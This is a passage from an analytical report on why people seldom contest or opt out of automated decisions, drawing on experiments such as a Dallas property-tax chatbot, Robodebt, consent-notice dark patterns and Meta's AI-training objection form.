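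All these results from the letter experiment come from the paper's May 2022 draft. The journal version (Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner, 2025) still concludes that expected savings and filing frictions both matter, and still puts a dollar value on the frictions. The draft also tested whether learning the average tax rate affected protests, a question that *Paying Your Fair Share* (Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner, 2024) addresses separately.

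### An AI chatbot for homeowners

*Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* (Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI chatbot, which, unlike a letter, can answer people's questions. All 645 Dallas County households recruited for the study got access to a website with information about their property, filing instructions and supporting evidence. For a random half, the site also included the chatbot, and 78% of these households started a conversation with it.

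Among households without the chatbot, 41.4% filed an appeal without an agent, compared with 50.5% of those with it, an increase of 9.1 points. If the chatbot had no effect on people who never used it, it raised filing by nearly 12 points among those who did.

The sample was small, so the true effect could be much larger or smaller. A summary of *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* gives a p-value of 0.021, so a gap at least this large would appear about 2% of the time if the chatbot had no effect. This implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 17 points.

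Both groups had the same facts, instructions and evidence, so access to these cannot explain the gap. Records of people's clicks and conversations suggest that the chatbot helped them judge their own case, for example by helping them work out which nearby houses best supported a lower valuation. Households with the chatbot also relied less on the site's ready-made comparison reports and more often uploaded their own evidence.

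In the trial's registration, *Artificial Intelligence and Tax Behavior* (Holz, 2026), the researchers had predicted that the chatbot might help people decide whether an appeal was worthwhile as well as guide them through the process. The explanation is still less certain than the overall result, because the researchers did not randomly vary the kind of help the chatbot gave. Some people may also have decided against an appeal after talking to it, in which case the 9.1 points are a net figure.

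Households with the chatbot spent an average of 17.3 minutes on the website, compared with 12.1 for the others, but were still more likely to file. This suggests that uncertainty about the work involved can be a bigger obstacle than the time it takes.

The increase in filing was smaller among homeowners with less education, those with cheaper houses, and those from racial or ethnic minorities. These differences were large but imprecisely estimated, and not all were statistically significant. The consistency across all three groups gives the pattern some weight, but it is only suggestive. If it is real, equal access to a chatbot could widen existing gaps in who appeals. Minority homeowners already appeal less often, partly because they lack information and expect discrimination, according to an Indiana survey experiment by Holz, Novgorodsky and Simon (2023), *Racial Inequality in Property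 Tax Appeals*.

The 645 households were far from typical. They made up only about 1.4% of the 45,200 households that Holz (2026) invited by postcard. The postcard offered a free tool to help people decide whether to protest, which would mainly attract people who were already considering it. Even without the chatbot, these households were almost five times as likely to file a protest as those in the earlier experiment that received no letter.

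The chatbot's 9.1-point effect is nearly twice the fuller letter's 4.98, but the letter raised filing by more relative to its comparison group (57%, against 22% for the chatbot) and reached far more people. The letter produced about 35 additional protests per 1,000 households that received it, while the chatbot added only one or two per 1,000 postcards that led to the chatbot version of the site. The chatbot figure leaves out any appeals that the website itself prompted, and the researchers excluded some households that had already filed. Still, the difference is so large that simple help in the decision letter may well achieve more than excellent help behind a link.

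In a survey that the paper cites, 40% of Texas homeowners who had appealed without an agent had used a general-purpose AI tool such as ChatGPT. Some households in the experiment's comparison group probably did the same, so the experiment compares a chatbot built for the task with whatever help people found for themselves. It may therefore understate the difference between having AI help and having none. It also measures appeals filed, not appeals won.

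### Help with a form compared with information about it

*The Role of Application Assistance and Information in College Decisions* (Bettinger, Long and colleagues, 2012) compared practical help with information more directly, in a US experiment run with the tax preparation company H&R Block. Some low-income customers received immediate help with the federal student aid form, for themselves or their children, along with information about the aid available. Others received only the information, and a comparison group received neither. The trial involved 26,162 people at 156 tax offices in Ohio and North Carolina, according to a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials.

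Help with the form substantially increased applications. Bettinger and colleagues found that 36% of final-year school students whose parents received this help completed two years of college within the next three years, compared with 28% in the comparison group. Information alone did not improve these outcomes, and an earlier version of the paper, *The Role of Simplification and Information in College Decisions* (Bettinger, Long and colleagues, 2009), reports that it had no significant effect on applications.

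This evidence is analogous, because the families were applying for aid and had not been refused it. They also had help from someone who was already preparing their taxes, so much of the financial information was at hand. People contesting an AI decision rarely have such help. J-PAL estimated that the programme cost about $88 per participant, and the researchers thought a more automated version would probably cost less.

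The Dallas letters show that written information can work if it tells people what to do. Telling people about the expected savings also increased appeals there, but everyone in that experiment had been promised filing instructions. A refusal letter that describes the right to appeal but leaves people to find the form is closer to the information that failed in the student aid trial.

It is less clear how much a deployer would achieve by making a form slightly shorter. *Subjective Costs of Tax Compliance* (Choi and Jurow Kleiman, 2023) asked taxpayers how much they would pay to make filing a tax return less unpleasant. They worried more about making accidental mistakes than about the time filing took. They valued eliminating all the work, but placed almost no value on saving a little time.

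These answers seem to conflict with the Dallas results, where partial help led more people to file. As well as saving time, the letters may have reduced the risk of mistakes by showing owners a completed example. The two studies also measured different things, since one asked people what they would pay and the other observed what they did. Choi and Jurow Kleiman's result is analogous evidence, but it is a good reason to test whether a shorter form increases appeals rather than assume it will.

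US taxpayers can claim a standard deduction or list their deductible expenses, which takes more work but sometimes saves more tax. *How Taxing Is Tax Filing* (2020) examined actual tax returns and found that people gave up large savings to avoid the extra paperwork. According to *Estimating the Costs of Filing Tax Returns and the Potential Savings* (2021), filling in returns for people in advance could substantially reduce their filing costs. A lender or insurer could likewise fill in an appeal form in advance, since it already holds the applicant's details and the data behind the decision.

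### Deadlines and repeat appeals

Dallas homeowners had from 15 May to 15 June to protest in 2020, and they usually file close to the deadline. Someone who starts in the last week has little time to get a builder's estimate or photographs of a damaged roof. An earlier reminder may not help much if the person cannot get the evidence sooner. If people could file first and send documents later, they could decide to object before doing the work of proving their case.

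The work continues after filing. Nathan and colleagues found that, among protests that owners filed themselves in 2020 and whose outcome the county recorded, 43.7% were settled informally and 35.2% went to a formal hearing. In the remaining 21.1%, the owner withdrew the protest or the review board dismissed it, as it does when an owner misses a hearing. Some of these owners may have given up because they realised their case was weak, not because of the effort. The county held hearings by phone that year because of the pandemic, and attending in person would have taken more time.

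The county's rules for missed hearings are fairly lenient. An owner can reschedule once without giving a reason, even after missing the hearing, by asking within four days. An owner who loses before the board can go to court, binding arbitration or the State Office of Administrative Hearings, but each has a rigid deadline (APTC, *Texas Property Tax Updates*, 2024).

Even owners who win may have to protest again the next year, because the county can set a new value. Only 28.6% of owners who protested on their own in 2019 did so again in 2020, while 62.7% of those who used an agent protested through an agent again. Agents often work under long-term contracts and keep filing until the owner submits a form to remove them. The two groups may have had different amounts at stake, and some owners who won in 2019 may have been satisfied with their new valuation. But the gap is consistent with people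 giving up when they have to start again each time and continuing when someone else files for them. A nursing home patient may have to start again within days, as Glennette Kell allegedly did.

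## Psychological costs of stress, stigma and expected failure

Most of the Dallas homeowners who received filing instructions and a ready-made argument still did not protest. Some had little to gain, and others may have dreaded the process or assumed they would lose. These psychological costs can stop a challenge in four ways, each affecting a different part of the rule that a person contests when p × V > L + C + S.

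| Mechanism | What the person might think | Effect on the decision to contest |
|---|---|---|
| Stress that uses up attention | "I can't face this letter today" | Every form and deadline takes more effort, so L and C rise as well as S |
| Stigma or fear of accusation | "They'll think I'm a cheat" | S rises, and the person may be too ashamed to ask for help |
| Fear of retaliation | "They'll hold it against me" | The person risks a further loss on top of the original one |
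| Belief that objecting is pointless | "They never change their minds" | p falls |

### How an injury becomes a claim

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) described three steps that come before any formal dispute. People have to recognise that something has injured them (naming), then hold another person or organisation responsible (blaming), and then ask them for a remedy (claiming). Most injuries never get that far, so researchers who study only courts and complaints miss them.

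When scheduling software gives a warehouse worker a low rating and she gets fewer shifts, she may put it down to a slow month and not realize she has been harmed. She may see that something is wrong but blame herself for working too slowly. Or she may hold her manager responsible but keep quiet because she needs the shifts she still has. Stigma encourages self-blame, and Felstiner, Abel and Sarat noted that people who blame themselves are less likely to complain. Fear of retaliation and a sense of futility mostly deter people who already hold someone else responsible.

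AI might be expected to make it harder to assign blame, since one company may have built the tool, another sold it and a third used it. People might also feel that arguing with a computer is pointless.

### Willingness to contest AI and human decisions

In *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) tested this in a survey experiment with 5,000 people in the US. Everyone read about a hiring decision with no clear right answer and then about a plainly mistaken decision on unemployment benefits. For each case, the researchers randomly varied whether an AI algorithm or a human had made the decision. They then asked people what they would do if the same thing happened to them.

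| | Hiring, by AI | Hiring, by a human | Benefits, by AI | Benefits, by a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought the process unfair | 65% | 23% | 70% | 42% |
| Of those, likely to complain or appeal | 48.5% | 46.0% | 87.2% | 79.8% |
| Share of the whole group who thought it unfair and would probably complain or appeal | 32% | 11% | 61% | 33% |

The last row multiplies the first two, so it leaves out anyone who would appeal against a decision they thought fair. People were far more likely to see an injury when a machine had made the decision, but once they saw one, they were about as willing to act against a machine as against a person, or slightly more so. The true difference in willingness could be larger, because people who object even to a human's decision may generally be quicker to complain.

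Treyger and colleagues also asked people who would do nothing why they wouldn't act. In the hiring case, 44% of the AI group said the odds of success were low, compared with 61% of the human group. About 24% of the AI group and 30% of the human group said it was hard to work out who was to blame. These answers don't support the idea that AI makes people feel more helpless or more confused about responsibility. But few people answered the question, and the researchers did not think the results were strong enough to highlight.

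Intentions are also a poor guide to behaviour. In the survey, 87% of the people who objected to the AI's benefits decision said they would probably complain or appeal, but patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2024. Many real denials are less obviously wrong than the one in the survey, and respondents did not have to find a form, miss work or wait.

The reasons an organisation gives can also affect whether people see an injury at all. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany imaginary official decisions about a refugee's transfer, a daycare place and a university application. Some participants received no reasons or only a statement that officials had followed the applicable regulations. Others saw the general criteria or an explanation of how the criteria applied to the case. Case-specific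 explanations made decisions seem fairer, especially automated ones, and largely closed the gap in perceived fairness between automated and human decisions.

That is good if the decision is right, but a well-written explanation of a wrong decision could persuade the person that there is nothing to contest. Henning and Langenbach measured only how fair the decisions seemed, so their experiment does not show whether this happens.

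### Stress and stigma when demands are lifted

In March 2020, Denmark unintentionally tested how much of people's distress comes from official demands. Unemployed people normally had to apply for several jobs a week, record their efforts and meet caseworkers, and could lose their benefits if they did not. The prime minister announced a pandemic lockdown on the evening of the 11th, and from the next morning until 27 May the government suspended all these demands and kept paying benefits.

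Baekgaard, Sass Mikkelsen and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Compliance Demands in Government Benefit Programs Improves the Psychological Well-Being*, used the suspension in three studies:

- In April 2020 they surveyed members of an unemployment insurance fund and reminded a randomly chosen group about the suspended demands before asking how they felt.
- They compared 1,041 survey responses that members of the same fund gave just before the suspension with 1,573 that members gave just after it.
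- They surveyed people on social benefits, a lower payment for those without unemployment insurance, and chose at random who received the invitation before the suspension and who received it afterwards. This produced 508 responses from before and 276 from after.

The last study gives the best evidence about a real change in demands. In the second study, members chose when to reply, and fewer parents replied before the suspension than after it.

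Lighter demands increased people's sense of autonomy in all three studies and reduced stress in two, but had no clear effect on stigma. The detectable effects were small, between 0.12 and 0.21 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person from after the change would be better off than one from before it about 53% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the change had no effect.

The lockdown probably does not explain the improvement, because other research found that Danes in general felt worse during it. It is harder to separate the effect of the paperwork from that of the threatened penalties, because the government suspended both. People may have felt better because their income was safe.

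This evidence is analogous, but it suggests that a shorter appeal form would relieve only a little of the distress that follows a refusal. Baekgaard and colleagues think much of the strain comes from unemployment and money worries. A family facing a nursing home bill has similar worries that will last until somebody pays the bill.

Stress can still strongly affect whether people file an appeal. Baekgaard and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that unemployment and poverty use up the mental resources people need to plan ahead and stay on task, but they did not test this. If it holds for appeals, a distressed person is more likely to miss a deadline.

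The findings on stigma fit the earlier tax credit experiment, in which messages meant to reduce stigma did not lead more people to claim. But in both settings, the authorities thought people were entitled to the money they were claiming or receiving. An accusation of fraud could be much more shaming, and neither result shows how people respond to one.

### Why refused people report more burden

Surveys often measure burden by asking people how difficult or stressful a procedure was, but the answers depend partly on whether people got what they wanted. In *Not Just the Rules*, Hansen and Halling (2026) analysed about 4,000 responses to a German survey on dealings with public bodies. They also ran an experiment with 1,624 people in Denmark, randomly varying both the demands and the outcome. In both studies, people who received a favourable outcome reported less burden.

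An earlier experiment, *Beyond the rules* (2014), found that the outcome affected perceptions of red tape as much as the rules did. It had only 81 participants, so the larger Danish experiment is more convincing.

This makes organisations hard to compare. Suppose two insurers use identical forms, but one approves 90% of requests and the other 60%. If approved patients rate the burden at 3 out of 10 and refused patients rate it at 6, the first insurer will average 3.3 and the second 4.2, even though the paperwork is the same. An insurer could even make its form longer and still improve its score by approving more requests.

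The problem is worse for appeals, because everybody who files one has already been refused. A survey taken after the ruling would also mix the strain of the appeal with the pleasure of winning or the disappointment of losing. Researchers can avoid some of this by surveying people before they know the result, or by comparing only people with the same result. They can also record the hours people spend and the documents they have to find.

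But people still feel the burden they report. If a refusal makes the next form seem more burdensome, a person is more likely to abandon it, however short it is. Self-reports may therefore be a reasonable way to predict who will give up, even if they are a bad way to judge the form itself. Hansen and Halling raise the doubt about measurement, but their two studies do not test whether reported burden predicts who drops out.

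### Fear of retaliation

Many people who could contest a decision still depend on the organisation that made it. An employee will need her manager's goodwill next month, and a patient may need the same insurer to approve another scan. The risk can be added to the rule:

p × V > L + C + S + q × R

Here q is the chance of retaliation, as the person believes it to be, and R is what the retaliation would cost them.

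A small risk of losing work can outweigh a good chance of correcting a rating. Suppose the warehouse worker would gain $2,000 from a corrected rating and the other costs of contesting it come to $500, so she needs to be more than 25% sure of winning. If she also sees a 5% chance that complaining will cost her $10,000 in lost shifts, her expected costs rise to $1,000 and she needs to be more than 50% sure.

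People can still fear retaliation when the law prohibits it. California's privacy law, the basis for its rules on automated decisions, forbids businesses to retaliate against employees and job applicants who use their rights. But an applicant who complains about one rejection and is then rejected again can seldom tell whether the complaint contributed.

Surveys can easily miss this fear. Treyger and colleagues' survey listed six reasons for doing nothing, including cost, effort and low odds of success, but not retaliation. Their hiring case also involved a job applicant, who has less to lose than an employee. Appeal rates don't measure this fear either, because an employee who is too afraid to appeal leaves no record, just like one who is satisfied.

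### The expectation of losing

Doctors often say they do not appeal an insurer's refusal of care because they expect to lose. *Are patients giving up on prior authorization denials they could win?* (Shryock, 2026) reports a 2025 survey by the American Medical Association, which represents US doctors. Asked why they do not appeal, 59% said that past experience suggested they would lose, 52% said they lacked staff time and 49% said the patient could not wait.

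Medicare Advantage insurers reverse most appealed denials. The doctors' pessimism may still be justified, since the cases they don't appeal could be weaker and they also deal with other kinds of insurer. But doctors with a few bad experiences could easily underestimate their chances, because they do not see how other doctors' appeals turn out.

Patients also give up. Shryock describes a November 2026 survey of 500 US adults who had needed an insurer's prior authorization for themselves or a relative in the previous two years. Of the 273 who had faced a delay, a denial or a restriction on medication, 62% said they had given up on care.

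In the same survey, 44% of respondents said they had appealed. The outcomes were:

| Outcome of the appeal | Share |
|---|---|
| Decision overturned | 47% |
| Decision upheld | 24% |
| Still waiting | 20% |
| Gave up partway through | 8% |

Patients won about two-thirds of the appeals that received a ruling. Shryock concludes that they won about as often as they lost, but this understates their success because it counts pending and abandoned appeals as losses.

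Penguin Ai, which sells prior authorization software to insurers and healthcare providers, commissioned the survey and did not say how it recruited people. The 62% figure counts people who gave up on care rather than on an appeal, and it includes people who faced only a delay. The survey is only indirect evidence about AI decisions because it did not separate out those that AI helped to make. It shows that many people gave up but does not establish that they did so because they expected to lose.

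Expecting to lose is sometimes realistic. Glennette Kell allegedly received new denials soon after winning an appeal, so she had good reason to doubt that winning again would get her the care. The value of winning (V) had fallen for her, as well as her expected chance of winning (p), so a letter about how many appeals succeed would not have helped much.

### Wanting an appeal and being satisfied with one

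People like having a right to appeal even if they never use it. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 US job seekers to make eight choices each between pairs of imaginary hiring systems. The researchers randomly varied who made the decision, how many qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected, and whether applicants could get an explanation, an appeal to a human or other safeguards.

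| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance that people chose it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI makes suggestions, instead of AI deciding alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| Applicants can appeal to a human | 15.6 |
| Applicants receive a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

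People valued an appeal about as much when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants as when it wrongly rejected 30%, even though a qualified applicant is three times as likely to need one at the higher rate. This suggests that people wanted appeals for more than correcting mistakes. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a change of up to five percentage points as negligible, and the result also passed a stricter test of three points.

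One explanation is that people see a hearing as a sign of respect. Another is that they did not think about how well the appeal would work, since they were told only that it was available. Wang and colleagues accept that their results fit the first explanation but do not prove it. If that explanation is right, being heard has a value that the rule for contesting leaves out, and some people would appeal a decision even if they expected it to stand.

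Results from content moderation are less encouraging. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) report a large online experiment on unfavourable decisions by a social media platform's algorithm. They compared several appeal designs with having no appeal. None of the designs made people see the system as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control.

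The appeals people wrote suggest why. Many disputed the decision itself, but people also objected to the purpose of content moderation, the use of automation and the system's inconsistency. Even a successful appeal about one post cannot settle these broader complaints.

The two experiments are compatible, because people can find a right to appeal attractive before a decision and still feel powerless when they need to use it. Wang and colleagues asked people to compare systems before any decision, when an appeal required nothing of them and offered the prospect of protection. Vaccaro and colleagues studied people's reactions to a decision that had gone against them.

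Neither experiment measured how many people would use a real appeal. A job seeker may want the right to appeal but never use it, and a user who thinks a platform is deeply unfair may still appeal to get an account back. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier study of rejected borrowers, who cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. This finding is also about preferences, but it suggests that a human reviewer may not satisfy people if the answer takes months.

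### Robodebt and the work of disproving a debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme combined several of these pressures. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used automated data from the tax office to accuse welfare recipients of owing it money, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Recipients had reported their earnings every two weeks, while the tax office held annual totals. The scheme relied on income averaging, which divided a year's earnings evenly across 26 fortnights and treated the result as what the person had earned in each one.

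Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost her job and received benefits for the second half. She correctly reported no earnings while on benefits. Her annual income was $26,000, so averaging attributed $1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 when she earned nothing. If that income would have reduced her benefit by $450 a fortnight, the system would have calculated a debt of $5,850. People with irregular work were especially likely to face such errors, and many people need benefits because their work is irregular.

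The Australian government asked people to prove that the averaged figures were wrong, often with payslips or bank statements from years earlier. If they failed, it could treat the average as their real income. Many people in Michigan never saw the agency's questions, but in Australia even someone who read the letter immediately might have to track down an employer that had since closed.

The work itself was stressful, and the accusation made it worse. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that the scheme "made many people feel like criminals". SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that some people went without food and some died by suicide. These harms are far more serious than the modest changes in stress in the Danish studies, and a survey of average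 stress would be a poor way to detect them.

The letters could also lead people to blame only themselves. If a person knew that the figures came from the tax office and could not remember what she had earned in a particular fortnight five years earlier, she might reasonably assume that the mistake was hers. Many recipients also still relied on the government for their income, so they had reason to fear antagonising it, whether or not it would have punished them.

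Robodebt, like the Michigan system, is direct evidence about AI only if AI is defined broadly. It is also an extreme case, because the method was unlawful and the government applied it to hundreds of thousands of people.

A class action eventually won compensation that few people could have won alone. AAP News reports that it was launched by Katherine Prygodicz, a Sydney woman whom the government had twice pursued for a debt of more than A$14,000. An early settlement provided $112 million. After the Royal Commission uncovered new information, lawyers sought more, and on 23 June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved a further settlement of $548.5 million. About 125,000 registered claimants will share $475 million of it, an average of $3,800 each. SBS News puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion.

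Paying the compensation has taken further work. In August the class action's funder took a dispute over its own payout to the appeals court (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). Parliament also had to ensure that compensation would not reduce people's benefits. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a site that tracks Australian legislation, lists a bill to do this as introduced on 10 September and passed by 18 September. In early September AAP News expected claimants to be paid before the end of 2026, seven years after the scheme ended.

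## Opt-outs and objections made before a decision

Someone who opts out of an automated system has to act before the organisation has decided anything, and their effort is wasted if the system would have approved them. People who received a Robodebt letter at least knew what the government had decided about them and how much money was at stake.

People may also have to opt out many times. An appeal deals with one refusal, but a job seeker who doesn't want software to score her has to find and use the opt-out at every employer she applies to. If she does nothing at one of them, that employer can treat her silence as acceptance.

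A small change adapts the rule for contesting a decision to opt-outs. Opting out is worthwhile when

d × H > L + C + S

where d is the chance, as the person sees it, that the system will make a harmful mistake that the alternative would avoid, and H is the cost of that mistake. In the earlier example, a person with a 60% chance of reversing a $2,000 refusal expected to gain $1,200 by appealing. Someone who has not yet applied, and puts the chance of such a refusal at 4%, expects to gain only $80 by opting out. The same two hours of paperwork could be a good investment for the first person and a waste of time for the second.

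### Why people keep the default

A default applies to people who make no choice. Changing it takes effort, so a person who means to object next week can easily miss the deadline. Many people don't notice that they have a choice, because the message about it looks like other privacy updates. Others notice but take the default as advice, assuming that the organisation or a regulator picked the option that suits most people. That assumption is reasonable when an employer enrols its staff in a pension, but not when a company profits from the data it collects.

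Each of these reasons needs a different remedy. A one-click refusal saves effort but doesn't help people who never open the message. A screen that requires an answer gets people's attention, but its wording can still steer them. Low opt-out rates are also hard to interpret. If 2% of users opt out, the other 98% could be happy with the system or unaware of it.

### Choice screens and consent notices

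Several experiments have measured how much the design of a choice affects what people choose. None involved automated decisions about people, so they apply here by analogy.

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) offered people a data protection and identity theft plan and randomly varied the screens for accepting or declining it. Participants believed they would have to pay, although nobody did. The neutral screen had plain accept and decline buttons. The mild version labelled acceptance as recommended and sent people who wanted to decline through further screens. The aggressive version added pages about identity theft that people had to wait through. Slides published by the California Privacy Protection Agency (2022) give the results.

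| Screens | Accepted, among people who finished | Accepted, counting people who quit as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11% | 11% |
| Mildly manipulative | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressively manipulative | 42% | 37% |

The difference between 42% and 37% implies that about 12% of the people who saw the aggressive screens quit. Counting them as refusals makes sense when a company is selling something, but with an opt-out, the company goes ahead if the person quits. The same behaviour would then leave about 49% of people with the result the company wanted.

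Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, tested eight common designs of the notices that websites use to ask for permission to collect data. Removing the refuse button from the first page, so that refusing took an extra click, raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Putting more detailed choices on the first page lowered consent by 8 to 20 points. Consent did not differ between banners and notices that blocked the page until the person answered.

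That study had only 40 participants, so its exact figures are uncertain, but Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) found a similar pattern in a draft paper on how consent designs affect different people and firms. Their participants installed a browser extension that randomly changed the consent notices they saw as they browsed. Hiding the options behind another click had the biggest effect, while purely visual changes, such as making one button more prominent, had smaller ones. Even without any manipulation, people accepted all cookies more than half the time, so a fair design would not lead everyone to refuse.

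These experiments may understate how often people keep the default elsewhere, because participants saw the choice while using a website or answering a survey. An employer can put its opt-out in a privacy notice that most applicants never open.

### California's right to stop data sales

A 2020 study by the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports gives some reason to doubt that motivated consumers can and will protect themselves, which is what sceptics of regulation argue, according to Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues in *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?* Since January 2020, Californians have been able to tell companies to stop selling their personal information, and companies that sell it must put a clear opt-out link on their homepage. In May and June of that year, Consumer Reports asked volunteers to use this right with data brokers, which trade in information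 about people they have no direct relationship with.

The organisation analysed 642 requests by 403 people to 214 brokers, three per broker. Volunteers received the broker's web address and instructions to look for the link. At 42.5% of the sites, at least one of the three volunteers could not find it, and at 12.6% none could. Follow-up checks found that at least 24 brokers had no such link on their homepage.

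The table shows where 588 of the requests stood when the volunteers last reported.

| Result | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broker confirmed that it had stopped selling the data or soon would | 107 | 18% |
| Broker acknowledged the request but did not confirm this | 91 | 15% |
| Broker said it had no data on the person | 26 | 4% |
| Volunteer was waiting, unsure or had more to do | 275 | 47% |
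| Volunteer gave up | 42 | 7% |
| Volunteer could not continue | 40 | 7% |
| Broker said the law did not apply, or confirmed some other request | 7 | 1% |

Waiting does not always mean that a request failed. Of the volunteers' 247 requests that were waiting on a broker, 116 were no more than two days old at the last report. But 81 had been waiting for more than 21 days, roughly the legal deadline for a broker to comply.

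Volunteers most often held back because brokers asked for information they didn't want to give. They refused to send a picture of their government ID in 10 of 17 cases and a selfie in 6 of 7. The law did not require people to prove their identity to opt out. Their caution had some basis, since one location data broker, X-Mode, sent marketing to a researcher who had contacted it only to opt out.

Most requests took less than 15 minutes, and the most common answer was less than five. That is tolerable for one company, but California's register listed 234 brokers at the time, and opting out of them all at five minutes each would take 19.5 hours. If 14% of attempts failed, as in the study, about 33 brokers would still be selling the person's data.

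Consumer Reports recruited the Californian volunteers through its members, partner organisations and social media, and thought they probably knew more about privacy than most people. Others would presumably give up sooner or never start. The study took place only months after the law came into force, so some brokers may have improved their forms since.

### Meta's objection form

In 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told its European users that it would train AI models on their posts unless they objected. The case is only analogous, because training a model does not involve a decision about any particular user, but it also required people to refuse in advance. Meta said it had sent Europeans 2 billion notifications and emails since 22 May, with a link to an objection form (ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data*). The policy was due to take effect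 on 26 June.

On 6 June the Austrian privacy group noyb (2024) announced complaints to data protection authorities in 11 countries. It described the route from the email to an objection in detail. A user had to:

1. open an email with a subject line about a privacy policy update, which did not mention the right to object
2. find the link in the text, because the email had no button
3. log in, which then led to the ordinary news feed
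4. go back to the email and click the link again
5. select a country and type in an email address, although Meta already had this information
6. give reasons for objecting
7. submit the form and wait for approval

In its German complaint, noyb broke this down further, into 11 steps. According to Data Phoenix, Meta said people could reach its form in three clicks, and that the form had few fields and was easier to use than those of other AI companies in Europe. Meta counted the clicks needed to reach the form, while noyb counted everything from the email onwards.

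Requiring people to give reasons is the hardest step to justify. The GDPR allows people to object on grounds relating to their "particular situation", but few users would know what that means. Meta does not seem to have examined the answers closely, so the work of writing them apparently had no effect on the result. When noyb tested the form with "no reasons given" as the reason, Meta approved the objection within 50 seconds.

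This form covered only data from Meta's own services. A second form, linked near the end of a long information page, covered personal data from elsewhere. To use it, people had to find their personal data in an AI system's output, upload a screenshot and explain their concern. Someone who had never used Meta's AI could hardly do that, and the form offered no way to keep the data out of training.

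Meta paused its plans to train AI on personal data in June 2024 after Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), its main EU privacy regulator, raised concerns. When Meta tried again in 2025, objecting was easier. *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) says Meta had simplified the objection form, made it work inside the apps and given people more notice. People also no longer had to give a reason for objecting, according to *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), a guide from HmbBfDI, Hamburg's data protection authority.

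To object to AI training in the Instagram app, a user had to open their profile, go to the settings, find the privacy policy, tap the word "object" in it, then enter an email address and submit it (Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg). People with separate, unlinked accounts had to object for each one. An objection did not cover what other people posted, so a friend's public photo of someone who had objected could still end up in the training data.

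Timing mattered more than in most appeals. People can sometimes still recover money by appealing late, but a late objection could not remove their data from a trained model. Norway's consumer council, Forbrukerrådet (2025), complained that Meta had set a deadline of 27 May, the day training began, although the GDPR lets people object at any time. Meta did accept later objections, but applied them only to future training. Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg warned that only people who had objected by 26 May could completely prevent the use of their data.

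A German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta's AI training. The court refused on 23 May 2025. It found on preliminary review that Meta could rely on its legitimate interest in developing AI and did not need users' consent (Digital Policy Alert). BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR* notes that the court considered people's ability to object or make their posts private. The opt-out therefore helped to justify using the data of everyone who did not opt out, including people who had never seen the notice. The ruling ended only the urgent proceedings, and the parties could still bring a full case. In March 2026 the Irish regulator ruled on one of the 2024 complaints, and noyb lists that complaint as lost.

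Max Schrems, noyb's founder, had accused Meta of adding distractions so that "only a tiny number of users would actually bother to object". A count of objections would help test this, but the Irish regulator's May 2025 statement doesn't give one. According to the statement, Meta had to report by October 2025 on how well its safeguards were working. The 2 billion messages Meta sent come to about five for each of the roughly 400 million users noyb says were affected, but this doesn't show how many people read them or what they did in response.

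Even an exact count of objections would not show why other people did not object. If 4 million people, or 1%, had objected, the rest could include people who approved of the training, gave up at the login page or had abandoned their accounts. Comparing the share of visitors who completed the form in 2024 and 2025 would show more about its design, because visitors had at least tried to use it.

Users had to pay attention again in autumn 2026, when Meta announced new terms on using their data for AI. Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, reported that people in the UK and EU could still object to certain uses "for now". Norway's data protection authority said that people could opt out but that it was almost impossible to be certain it had worked (Digi.no's *Meta trener KI på brukernes innlegg og bilder* (2026)). The Californian volunteers were left waiting or similarly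 unsure after nearly half of their requests to data brokers. Someone who opts out may never see any difference, unlike a rejected applicant who wins an appeal and gets the job interview or the loan.

### One choice for every website

Consumer Reports recommended letting people opt out of all data sales in one step, through a signal from their browser. Global Privacy Control (GPC) is one such signal. Once a person turns it on, their browser adds a short code to its requests to websites, indicating that they do not want companies to sell or share their data. California and Colorado require businesses covered by their privacy laws to treat this as a valid opt-out. The person does not need to find a link or fill in a form at each site.

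A single opt-out setting changes the calculation, because the person makes the effort only once. Suppose stopping one broker from selling your data is worth 10 cents to you, and each form takes $1 worth of effort. None of the 234 forms is worth filling in, although stopping all the brokers would be worth $23.40. A setting that stopped them all for $1 worth of effort would be well worth turning on.

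In practice, a browser's opt-out signal doesn't work with every company that holds a person's data. The signal identifies a browser, so a broker that bought someone's name and address from a shop may be unable to match it to its records. The person also has to turn the signal on separately on a phone and a laptop, and can't easily check whether a company has obeyed it.

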